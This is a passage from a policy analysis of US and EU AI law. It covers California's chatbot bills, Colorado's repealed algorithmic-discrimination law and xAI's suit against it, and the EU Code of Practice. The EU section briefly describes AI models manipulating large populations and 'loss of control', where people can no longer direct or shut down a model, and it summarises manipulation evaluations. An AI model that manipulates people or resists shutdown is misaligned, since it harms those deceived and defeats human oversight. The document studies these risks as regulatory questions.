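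Sources describe the relationship between AB 1064 and SB 243 differently. Tech Policy Press called them "dueling proposals". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) later called AB 1064 "complementary" to SB 243. While both bills awaited Newsom's decision, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) described AB 1064 as the only bill on his desk that would protect children from companion chatbots.

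Ordinary legislative habits are enough to explain the separate bills. SB 53 grew out of Wiener's SB 1047. Padilla promoted SB 243 by citing the death that led to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. AB 1064 came from Bauer-Kahan and Common Sense Media. California's constitution also limits each statute to one subject. Courts interpret that rule generously, so a broad AI safety bill might have satisfied it, but the rule encourages legislators to write narrow bills whether or not they are worried about free speech.

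### From the veto to Adam's law

After the veto, Bauer-Kahan said she was open to discussing a new bill, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, wanted a better explanation of Newsom's concerns. The legislature did not override the veto. It removed the question from its agenda on January 22, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1064*.

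Meanwhile, campaigners had proposed ballot measures that would have let voters decide the issue. In a coalition letter of April 14, 2026, California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), business groups complained that these proposals would have limited the legislature's role. The letter refers to the proposals in the past tense, which suggests that a ballot measure had become less likely by then. The groups still opposed SB 1119, Padilla's new chatbot bill, unless he amended it, but they called it "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed that the legislature was taking up the subject again. The prospect of a ballot measure may have made them more willing to accept a bill.

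The legislators who wrote the rival 2025 bills now worked together. In April, Bauer-Kahan promoted SB 1119 and a companion bill, AB 2023, in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* lists Bauer-Kahan and Wicks among the coauthors. Another coauthor, the Republican Kate Sanchez, had voted against AB 1064 when it first reached the Assembly floor. The Senate passed SB 1119 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

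Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a California law named after Adam Raine sets time limits for minors and requires chatbots to have safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents. Companies that fail to act could be held liable. OpenAI supported the law, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

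Time limits and parental alerts are safer under the First Amendment than AB 1064's list of forbidden behaviours. A time limit restricts access to speech, but it applies regardless of what the chatbot is discussing. An alert depends on what the child writes, not on whether the chatbot's reply was accurate, but it raises a privacy problem because some children have good reasons to hide a crisis from their parents.

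SB 1119 amended the section of SB 243 that contains that law's main duties, and did not change SB 53. Padilla had also introduced SB 300 to amend the same section. It passed the Senate 38 to 0 in January and was awaiting a decision in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*. If SB 243 and SB 53 had been a single statute, legislators could still have amended only one part, but that might have given opponents a reason to reopen the rest.

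SB 1119 was one of 13 child-safety laws that Newsom signed that week. Another temporarily bans making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to journalist Jocelyn Wiener's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) reports that bills on employment, advertising and health care again proceeded separately.

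### Lawsuits against neighbouring laws

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged SB 243 under the First Amendment. Technology companies have focused instead on California's social media laws. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* describes an attempt by NetChoice, a trade group, to block mental health warnings that it argues would make platforms "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. If NetChoice wins, SB 243's warning about suitability for minors will be harder to defend.

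Meta, TikTok and Google have also sued over AB 1709, another of the 13 laws, which restricts features such as personalised feeds for users under 16. They argue that it violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, as Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports. In a similar case in August 2026, a federal trial judge ruled that the addictive design of the companies' feeds was not protected speech, according to *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief on the winning side. The ruling should help states defend limits on how long a child uses a chatbot, but it offers less support for rules about what the chatbot may say.

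No plaintiff in these lawsuits has asked a court to block SB 53. If the legislature had put all its AI rules in one statute, a company challenging the warnings could have asked for an injunction against the whole law, and California would have had to argue that the frontier provisions were severable before it could enforce them.

### Whether separation makes children wait

Critics can fairly object that a narrow frontier bill lets legislators address hypothetical disasters before current harms. Common Sense Media reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025. When the Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support for SB 243, it complained that companies would not have to file reports until July 2027 even though "harms are happening now".

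The timetable only partly supports this objection. SB 243 and SB 53 took effect on the same day, January 1, 2026, so the basic chatbot rules did not have to wait for the frontier law. The stronger rules took another eleven months after the veto, but Newsom's stated objection to AB 1064 was its breadth, and its rules would have been just as broad in a combined bill. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The same lobbyists would presumably have opposed a combined bill, perhaps with more money.

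A combined bill would have given child-safety groups some bargaining power, because Newsom could not have had a frontier law without making some concession to them. But he had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and was evidently willing to go without such a law, so legislators would more likely have weakened the child-safety rules until he accepted them.

The objection is more persuasive when applied to the two chatbot bills. Newsom pointed to SB 243 in his message vetoing AB 1064, so the weaker bill made it easier for him to reject the stronger one without appearing to ignore the problem. A drafter who wants strong chatbot rules should keep them out of the frontier bill and try to settle on one chatbot bill before it reaches the governor, as Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Wicks did in 2026.

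## Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law and the attacks on it

Colorado enacted SB 24-205, a law on AI and discrimination, in May 2024, sixteen months before California enacted SB 53. The law covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Critics said it would force AI models to repeat the state's views on race. xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the suit, and Colorado replaced the law before anyone had enforced it. Its history suggests what might happen to a frontier bill that also covered bias, although the Colorado law differed from SB 53 in several ways that have little to do with speech.

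### What the 2024 law required

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), algorithmic discrimination occurs when relying on an AI system leads to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" and puts people at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age, disability or religion. The word "impact" covers disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it burdens one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to.

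The law's main duties applied to high-risk systems, which made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in making one. These decisions affected the availability, cost or terms of education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Systems of any size could be high-risk depending on their use, so a general-purpose chatbot could become high-risk when an employer used it to rank applicants.

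Developers of these systems and the businesses that used them, called deployers, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer's duty covered only risks from the system's intended and contracted uses. Developers also had to tell deployers how they had tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it, publish a summary of how they managed the risk, and report probable cases to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them.

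A deployer had to:

- run a programme for managing the risk of discrimination
- complete an impact assessment every year, and after any substantial modification of the system
- tell people before using the system to help make a consequential decision about them
- give people the main reasons for a decision that went against them, and let them correct wrong data and appeal

A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if it met certain conditions, but it still owed people a duty of reasonable care and had to give them the notices.

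An exemption in the definition of algorithmic discrimination became the law's most criticised clause. It excluded using a system solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". For example, an engineering firm could use AI to find colleges where it had never recruited, so that more women would apply. On the natural reading, the firm could not favour women when choosing among applicants, because that would not expand the pool.

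Another clause came closer to regulating what chatbots say. It excluded question-answering chatbots from the high-risk category if their usage policy prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. Challengers could quote that phrase against the law, but the clause would have had little practical effect, because it did not exclude chatbots that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and other chatbots were outside the category anyway.

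The legislature also wrote that the law imposed no duty that adversely affected First Amendment rights. Such a clause shows good intentions but gives a company little guidance, because it does not identify any duty the company may ignore.

### Doubts and delays in Colorado

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations" on May 17, 2024. In his signing statement, which xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes at length, he worried that a patchwork of state laws would hamper innovation. He also objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent".

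Within a month, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the bill, announced that they wanted to revise it. Only Weiser could enforce the law, and in August 2025 he called it "really problematic". None of these statements, as xAI quotes them, mentions free speech. xAI had good reason to quote one that did, so Polis's and Weiser's public doubts were probably about cost, innovation and intent.

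Supporters of the bill stressed its benefits for people rejected by automated systems. In Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, policy analyst Grace Gedye called it "a step in the right direction" because it gave people explanations and let them correct information and appeal. Gedye thought the state would have to enforce it aggressively to stop companies from interpreting it in bad faith.

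Polis's point about intent also has a good answer. An employer might buy a screening program without knowing that it marks down graduates of women's colleges. Nobody intended the result, and a rejected applicant cannot see how the program scored other applicants. A law limited to intentional discrimination might never reach this case, while an annual impact assessment could reveal the problem.

The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser and several other Colorado politicians asked the legislature to postpone it until January 2027. At a special session that August, legislators considered a bill to repeal most of it but only delayed it until June 30, 2026. On March 17, 2026, a working group that Polis had convened proposed dropping the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination and narrowing the disclosures. No legislator had introduced the proposal when xAI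 sued three weeks later.

### xAI's claims

xAI, which was already challenging California's training-data law, sued Weiser in Colorado's federal district court on April 9, 2026. Its complaint combines several claims that would need different answers from the state:

- **Compelled speech.** xAI says that training its chatbot Grok involves editorial choices, and that the law would force it to rebuild Grok to express Colorado's views on fairness. It also objects to having to write and publish statements about algorithmic discrimination.
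- **Content and viewpoint discrimination.** The law applies when AI output concerns hiring or lending but not when it concerns protein folding. xAI adds that the diversity exemption favours one side of a political dispute.
- **Vagueness.** xAI says that the law does not adequately define terms such as "historical discrimination", which leaves the attorney general to decide what they mean.
- **Interstate commerce.** The law could apply to a system used anywhere in the country if it affected a single Colorado resident. xAI has no office in Colorado.
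- **Equal protection.** xAI says that the exemption writes discrimination into state law.

NetChoice also argued that the law compelled speech and reached too far beyond Colorado.

The commerce claim is the least useful for comparing Colorado's law with SB 53, because it has nothing to do with bias or speech. New York's RAISE Act also applies to companies based in other states, so a developer could make a similar argument against it. Such claims have been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A developer could also make part of the vagueness claim against SB 53, because it doesn't define words such as "material" and "meaningful".

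### Whether the law regulated speech

A decision not to hire someone is conduct, even if the employer announces it in words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech.

Disparate-impact liability also predates Colorado's law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for certain jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The ruling did not depend on whether the company meant to discriminate. xAI argues that Colorado's law is unnecessary because existing laws, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964, already prohibit intentional discrimination.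 But *Griggs* interpreted that same act, so the act also covers unintentional discrimination.

Suppose an employer asks Grok to score 100 male and 100 female job applicants, then interviews everyone who scores above 70. If 50 men and 20 women pass, the women may have a disparate-impact claim, and the employer would have to show that the scores relate to the job. The result would be the same if a manager had scored the applicants by hand. The employer has used Grok's scores to make a decision, and regulating that decision raises few free-speech problems.

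Colorado's definition also helps the law's defenders, because it covers only an "unlawful" difference in treatment or impact. On one reading, the law added precautions and paperwork to existing discrimination law without making any new result illegal. xAI instead reads the definition as covering "raw statistical imbalances". The definition does not settle which reading is right, but a drafter could have done so by naming the existing discrimination statutes.

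xAI has a better argument about the duty on developers. The same model that scores job applicants also answers the public's questions, so a change made for employers may affect everyone. xAI describes one method of reducing bias, in which a developer finds training sentences such as "he worked as an engineer" and adds matching ones that begin with "she". A model trained this way might also give a different answer when a student asks why few engineers are women. If a state demanded that change directly, it would be regulating a chatbot's account of a disputed social question.

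But the complaint overstates how often this would happen. It says that every way of complying would require changes to the training data, the model's internal design or its fine-tuning, but its own examples include changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each query. A developer could instruct the model to disregard names and sex only for customers who screen applicants, and leave the public chatbot unchanged. This might not remove all the bias, but the law required only reasonable care.

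xAI could also have avoided some of the duty by contract. Its terms for ordinary users already forbid using Grok for automated decisions about employment, credit or housing. Its terms for business customers do not expressly forbid this, and the complaint says that the company is gaining customers who will use Grok to help with decisions about lending, insurance and housing. Adding the prohibition would cost xAI some of these sales, which is a commercial loss and not obviously a restriction on its speech.

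The speech claim is therefore weak against the duties on employers and lenders but stronger against the duty on developers of general models, especially if a court accepts that training a model is expression. Colorado could have weakened the claim against developers by applying their duty only to products they sell for consequential decisions.

The viewpoint claim depends mostly on the diversity exemption. xAI argues that Colorado bans only "the wrong kind of disparate impact". Defenders can answer that advertising a job more widely harms nobody and that the exemption covered nothing more. But the exemption made a system's legality depend on whether its user wanted more diversity, so xAI could easily compare the law to ones that favour one opinion.

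The disclosure claim is stronger against the required public statement about managing "algorithmic discrimination" than against the instructions that tell an employer how a screening product works. The instructions resemble ordinary product information, but in the public statement the company had to describe itself using the state's term for a disputed concept. The Ninth Circuit found the same problem with AB 587, California's law on social media reports, though its decision does not bind courts in Colorado.

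### The Justice Department's intervention

On April 24, 2026, the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) based its challenge on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits when states can treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. It did not make a free-speech claim.

The Justice Department may have chosen an equal-protection claim for a procedural reason. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the government join the case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the United States a right to join an equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The choice of claim therefore does not show that the department thought xAI's speech claims were weak.

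The government argued that an AI system's results will always differ somewhat between groups, and that a business that fears liability will adjust the system until the differences disappear. The business would have to take race and sex into account to do this, so the government concluded that the state has pressured it into treating people differently on those grounds. The government also objected that the diversity exemption openly permits some discrimination.

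A business could often fix a disparity without considering anyone's race. If a lender's model uses postcodes that don't improve its predictions, the lender can remove them for all applicants. But the government's concern has some legal support. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had passed. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in that case that disparate-impact law and equal protection would eventually conflict.

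The argument would apply to much more than AI, because if pressure to avoid unequal results is itself unconstitutional, long-standing rules on employment tests are in doubt too. Removing the diversity exemption would have answered only the narrower objection to that exemption.

The department's public statements came much closer to alleging censorship than its legal claim did. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads its Civil Rights Division, said states may not make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Another official, Brett Shumate, said laws like Colorado's force models to "produce false results or promote ideological bias". A December 2025 executive order, which named the Colorado law and created a task force to sue states, had already made the claim about false results. A bill can evidently draw accusations like these even when the government's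 lawyers do not make a First Amendment claim.

### The pause and the replacement

Colorado did not oppose the intervention, and it joined the other parties in asking the court to pause enforcement of the 2024 law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27, in an order reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The order bars Weiser from taking action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules to implement the law. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

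A legislator introduced the replacement bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, and the Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) confirms that Polis signed it on May 14 and that it repeals and re-enacts the 2024 provisions. Rodriguez sponsored both laws, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the new one had broad support from both parties.

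Polis's working group had proposed removing the central duty before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot be the only reason for the change. It may have helped legislators agree, since they passed a bill within three weeks of the Justice Department's intervention after failing to agree for two years.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires businesses to tell people when AI will materially influence a consequential decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, the business has 30 days to explain what role the AI played. People can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Developers must give business customers instructions and describe known limitations. The bill does not impose a duty of reasonable care, require impact assessments, include a diversity exemption or use the term "algorithmic discrimination".

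Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's existing civil-rights laws. A developer can be held partly responsible for a customer's discriminatory decision, but only if the customer used the product in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This limit is close to the one that would have answered xAI's best argument about general-purpose models.

The new chatbot exclusion is a useful example for drafters. The 2024 version depended on a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content. The 2026 version applies if nobody markets or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output in them. A company can meet these conditions without restricting what the chatbot writes. The law also excludes search, content moderation, and tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review. That last exclusion probably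 covers an example in xAI's complaint, a judge who uses AI to list job applicants in a spreadsheet.

The repeal and the new duties take effect on January 1, 2027. The new act leaves the 2024 law's provisions in place until then, and their duties were due to start on June 30, 2026. This suggests that the old duties would apply for six months, although Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the 2024 law would never take effect. The gap seems to have had no practical consequence, because only Weiser could enforce those duties. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that he confirmed he would not do so over the summer.

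The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on August 11 for both SB 26-189 and a chatbot safety law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for October 26. SB 26-189 requires some of these rules by January 1, 2027. If Attorney General Weiser adopts them on December 31, xAI's request for an injunction will be due by January 28, so the new law will probably take effect without anyone enforcing it. As of mid-November, the docket showed no such request and no ruling on xAI's claims.

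xAI may need to rewrite much of its complaint, since the duty, the definition and the exemption that it attacks are all going. It could still challenge the disclosures, the law's reach outside Colorado and the vagueness of "materially influence".

### Which differences from SB 53 drew fire

The table compares both Colorado laws with SB 53.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
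| Harm | Algorithmic discrimination | No new category; existing civil-rights law applies | Catastrophic risk |
| Trigger | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | AI materially influences a consequential decision | Training or releasing a frontier model |
| Who must comply | Developers and users of such AI, with some relief for small users | Developers and users of such AI | Frontier developers, especially large ones |
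| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent discriminatory results | Notices, explanations, corrections and human review | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No | No |
| State enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Colorado's 2024 law relies on a concept of discrimination that includes unequal results nobody intended, and Americans disagree about whether such results are discrimination at all. They also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but hardly anyone denies that 50 deaths would be a harm. A developer can therefore write a framework under SB 53 without taking a position on a question of social justice. This difference between the two laws accounts for much of xAI's speech claim and nearly all of the Justice Department's rhetoric.

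A wider group criticized the duty to change results. Polis objected to it when he signed the bill, xAI said it would distort Grok, and the Justice Department said it would force businesses to count people by race. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer choose its own precautions and does not require a model to produce any particular pattern of answers.

Colorado could have dropped the diversity exemption, a single clause, and lost little. Advertising a job more widely seldom counts as unlawful discrimination, so most of the uses the clause protected probably needed no exemption. But xAI based its viewpoint claim on the clause, and the Justice Department used it as its simplest example. Drafters should be suspicious of any exemption that states a political goal when a neutral description, such as "expanding the pool of applicants", would cover the same conduct.

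The number of covered businesses probably did more to delay the law than any argument about speech. Hospitals, banks and landlords could all be deployers, so the law could have applied to thousands of companies that had never built an AI model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association both warned that the law would hamper innovation. By contrast, SB 53's full duties fall on a handful of very large developers, which can afford lobbyists but are in far fewer legislators' districts.

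SB 26-189 offers a rough way to tell these explanations apart. It removed the contested term, the duty to change results and the exemption, but it still covers a very large number of businesses, and it passed with support from both parties. Legislators evidently accepted the law's breadth once the duties were lighter, although lower compliance costs would also have won it votes.

xAI's own choice of targets is weaker evidence. Its headquarters are in California, yet neither its Colorado suit nor its suit over training data asks a court to block SB 53. This could mean that the company sees less threat to its speech in a law about catastrophes. It could also mean that SB 53 costs it little, since the law does not require it to describe its training data or answer for its customers' hiring decisions.

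In July 2026, two months after Polis signed the repeal of Colorado's old algorithmic-discrimination law, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled it out, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). If SB 53 had included a duty to prevent discriminatory results, the same attack would have covered its rules on weapons and cyberattacks.

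## The European alternative: counting manipulation as a systemic risk

The European Union regulates the same leading developers as California, but its rules also cover harm caused by what a model says. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers an advanced model in Europe has to consider whether the model could manipulate voters or damage fundamental rights. California's SB 53 requires neither. Drafters can therefore look to Europe for a working example of the duties that American frontier laws leave out, and of how companies respond to them.

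### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for developers of general-purpose models concern "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
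- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. A flood of false reports about attacks on polling stations could therefore be a systemic risk in Europe, since it harms society and interferes with the right to vote. SB 53 does not cover such reports.

Providers (roughly, the companies that develop models and put them on the market) must report serious incidents, which the Act defines just as broadly. The definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider might have to report an incident in which nobody was hurt.

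The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53. The Act also has no equivalent of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on these duties thought the threshold would soon cover too many companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

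### The four named risks

That guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The Code is voluntary. A company that signs it can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while a company that doesn't sign must show this some other way. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies only to models with systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four named risks:

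- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to build.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

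The first three overlap heavily with SB 53, although the European cyber risk includes a model helping a human attacker, which SB 53's cyberattack provision excludes.

The Code adds that manipulation is a particular concern in long conversations and when people can't reasonably detect the influence. Manipulation could "undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights", including by exploiting people's protected characteristics.

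Under this definition, a campaign could strategically distort beliefs by sending each voter only true statements, chosen to frighten that voter. The Code relies on the word "distortion" to separate manipulation from ordinary political persuasion but does not define it. A US court would probably consider a duty to prevent such distortion content-based, because the harm comes entirely from the effect of words on readers.

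A provider must also look for risks beyond the four. The Code lists examples that the provider "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and democratic processes, and risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". These content categories resemble the ones that led the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny to AB 587, California's social media law. The Code also lists risks to freedom of expression, so a provider might have to consider whether its model refuses too many lawful political questions.

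The provider has more discretion over these additional risks. It must consider them but can conclude that a particular risk is not systemic. For example, small and old models can write hateful posts, so a provider could argue that this risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

### How discrimination left the list and manipulation stayed

The Code's first draft, from November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside persuasion and manipulation. The final Code does not name it separately, but mentions discrimination among the additional risks and in the clause about protected characteristics. It also lists "discriminatory bias" as a model tendency that could be a source of systemic risk.

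The list narrowed in the drafts in between. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the second draft covered large-scale election interference but put many risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy violations, among those that a provider needed only to consider. MediaLaws objected that the provider would largely decide for itself whether election manipulation was serious enough to count, and considered a code of practice a risky way to handle the subject.

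By the third draft, in March 2025, the named risks were the present four. They appear in *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample company policy that the evaluation group METR based mainly on that draft. Fortune (2025) reported the next month that some Members of the European Parliament thought the latest draft had downgraded duties they wanted to keep mandatory. The final wording partly addresses such objections, since a provider must draw on the additional risks when it compiles its list.

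The Act's definition gives a plausible reason to treat discrimination and manipulation differently. An employer can discriminate with a simple program that ranks job applicants, so it is hard to call that risk specific to frontier models. Manipulation is easier to connect to advanced capabilities, because a better model can hold a longer conversation and adapt its arguments to each person.

This is close to the idea of marginal risk that California's legislators used to explain SB 53. Europe applied a similar test and dropped discrimination from the named risks but kept manipulation. California left out both, which makes it more likely that something other than marginal risk kept persuasion out of SB 53. The First Amendment is one possible explanation. Another is that EU officials were already used to regulating the subject, because the Digital Services Act of 2022 made large social media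 platforms assess risks to elections.

### What a provider must do about manipulation

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that is unusually good at long conversations. Under the Code, the provider must first write scenarios for how somebody might misuse the model. In one scenario, a political consultant could use the model to chat with 100,000 undecided voters at once and adapt its arguments to each voter's worries.

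The provider then gathers evidence. It can review research, interview members of vulnerable groups, and run experiments in which people talk to the model. It must also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it can't find any or the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The Code suggests that 20 business days or more is enough time for most evaluations.

Next, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. If the experiments changed the voting intentions of 3 percent of participants, the consultant's campaign might change 3,000 votes, assuming voters at home react like participants in a laboratory. Under the Code, the estimate can be rough, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

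The provider must also decide how much risk is acceptable. For each named risk, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It might set one tier at the persuasiveness of an average human canvasser and the next at that of a skilled one. If the risk is unacceptable once a safety margin is included, the provider may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It can do this by filtering the model's answers, training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it.

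Finally, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a report before releasing the model. The report must justify the decision to release, include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. The provider also publishes a summary if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

SB 53 would not require any of this, because persuasion is not on its closed list of model behaviours. The table shows what might happen if an American state copied the European duties.

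| Step | European duty | Likely First Amendment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Treat manipulation as a risk of the model | Makes the company accept the state's framing of a contested subject |
| Model | Write scenarios and estimate the harm | Resembles the children's risk reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* |
| Evaluate | Test how well the model manipulates people | Small, if the model does not have to pass |
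| Set criteria | Say how much manipulative ability is acceptable | Requires an opinion about political persuasion |
| Decide | Withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable | Resembles the release ban in SB 1047 |
| Mitigate | Reduce the risk, for example by filtering answers | Restricts speech because of its effect on readers |
| Report | Explain the decision to officials | Compels speech, though mostly in confidence |

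American drafters could most safely borrow the evaluation step. A bill could require developers to test whether a model changes people's minds by deceiving them, but let them release it whatever the result. Requiring them to publish the results would be riskier, because the state would be choosing persuasion as a subject that companies must discuss.

### What companies have signed and published

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign and, according to Kroet (2025), argued that the Code restricts innovation.

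| Company | Chapters signed | Manipulation in its published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Google | All three | Yes, with an "exploratory" capability level |
| OpenAI | All three | Yes, without measurable tiers |
| Anthropic | All three | Yes |
| xAI | Safety and Security | Yes, in the version of June 2026 |
| Meta | None | Not a risk category in the version of July 2025 |

xAI's choice is surprising for a company that is suing two American states over compelled speech, because the chapter it signed is the one that covers manipulation and false content. It may have had little to lose, since the Act requires it to deal with systemic risk anyway.

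xAI's frameworks suggest that the European rules changed what the company wrote. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it published to comply with SB 53, discusses two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) named harmful manipulation as a separate area of risk and cited the European Code in a footnote.

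In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tested for before releasing a model. An outside safety researcher told Fortune that this was reasonable, because persuasion is difficult to test in advance and harder to define than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The researcher thought OpenAI could deal with disinformation through its terms of service.

OpenAI (2026) brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework gives election interference and influence operations as examples of manipulation, but it sets no tiers for the risk and does not estimate its probability or severity. OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release.

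This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. But the document is only a public summary, and OpenAI must give the AI Office its full framework.

Google has done more to measure the problem. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability level for manipulation in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Google recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other misuse and society can defend itself.

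*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Researchers told a model to manipulate some participants and compared them with others it was not told to manipulate. They measured attitudes before and after, and tested behaviour with tasks such as simulated investments. Success at manipulation in one area did not predict success in another, and the model was least effective on health. A test on investments may therefore be a poor guide to manipulation in elections, which makes a single legal threshold for manipulation hard to write.

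The company distinguishes manipulation from "rational" persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest. This distinction works fairly well when someone is talked into a bad investment, but it is much less useful for a vote, because officials would have to decide what was in the voter's interest.

In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as the framework that SB 53 requires. But the company's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that the framework also covers harmful manipulation.

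California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its frontier AI framework. If the developer uses the same document in Europe, the state's attorney general could try to fine it for breaking a promise about manipulation that it made for European officials. The developer would answer that SB 53 covers only the parts about catastrophic risk. A drafter can settle the matter by requiring developers to follow only those parts. Otherwise, a narrow American law might enforce speech-related promises that its legislators never asked for.

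### The censorship charge
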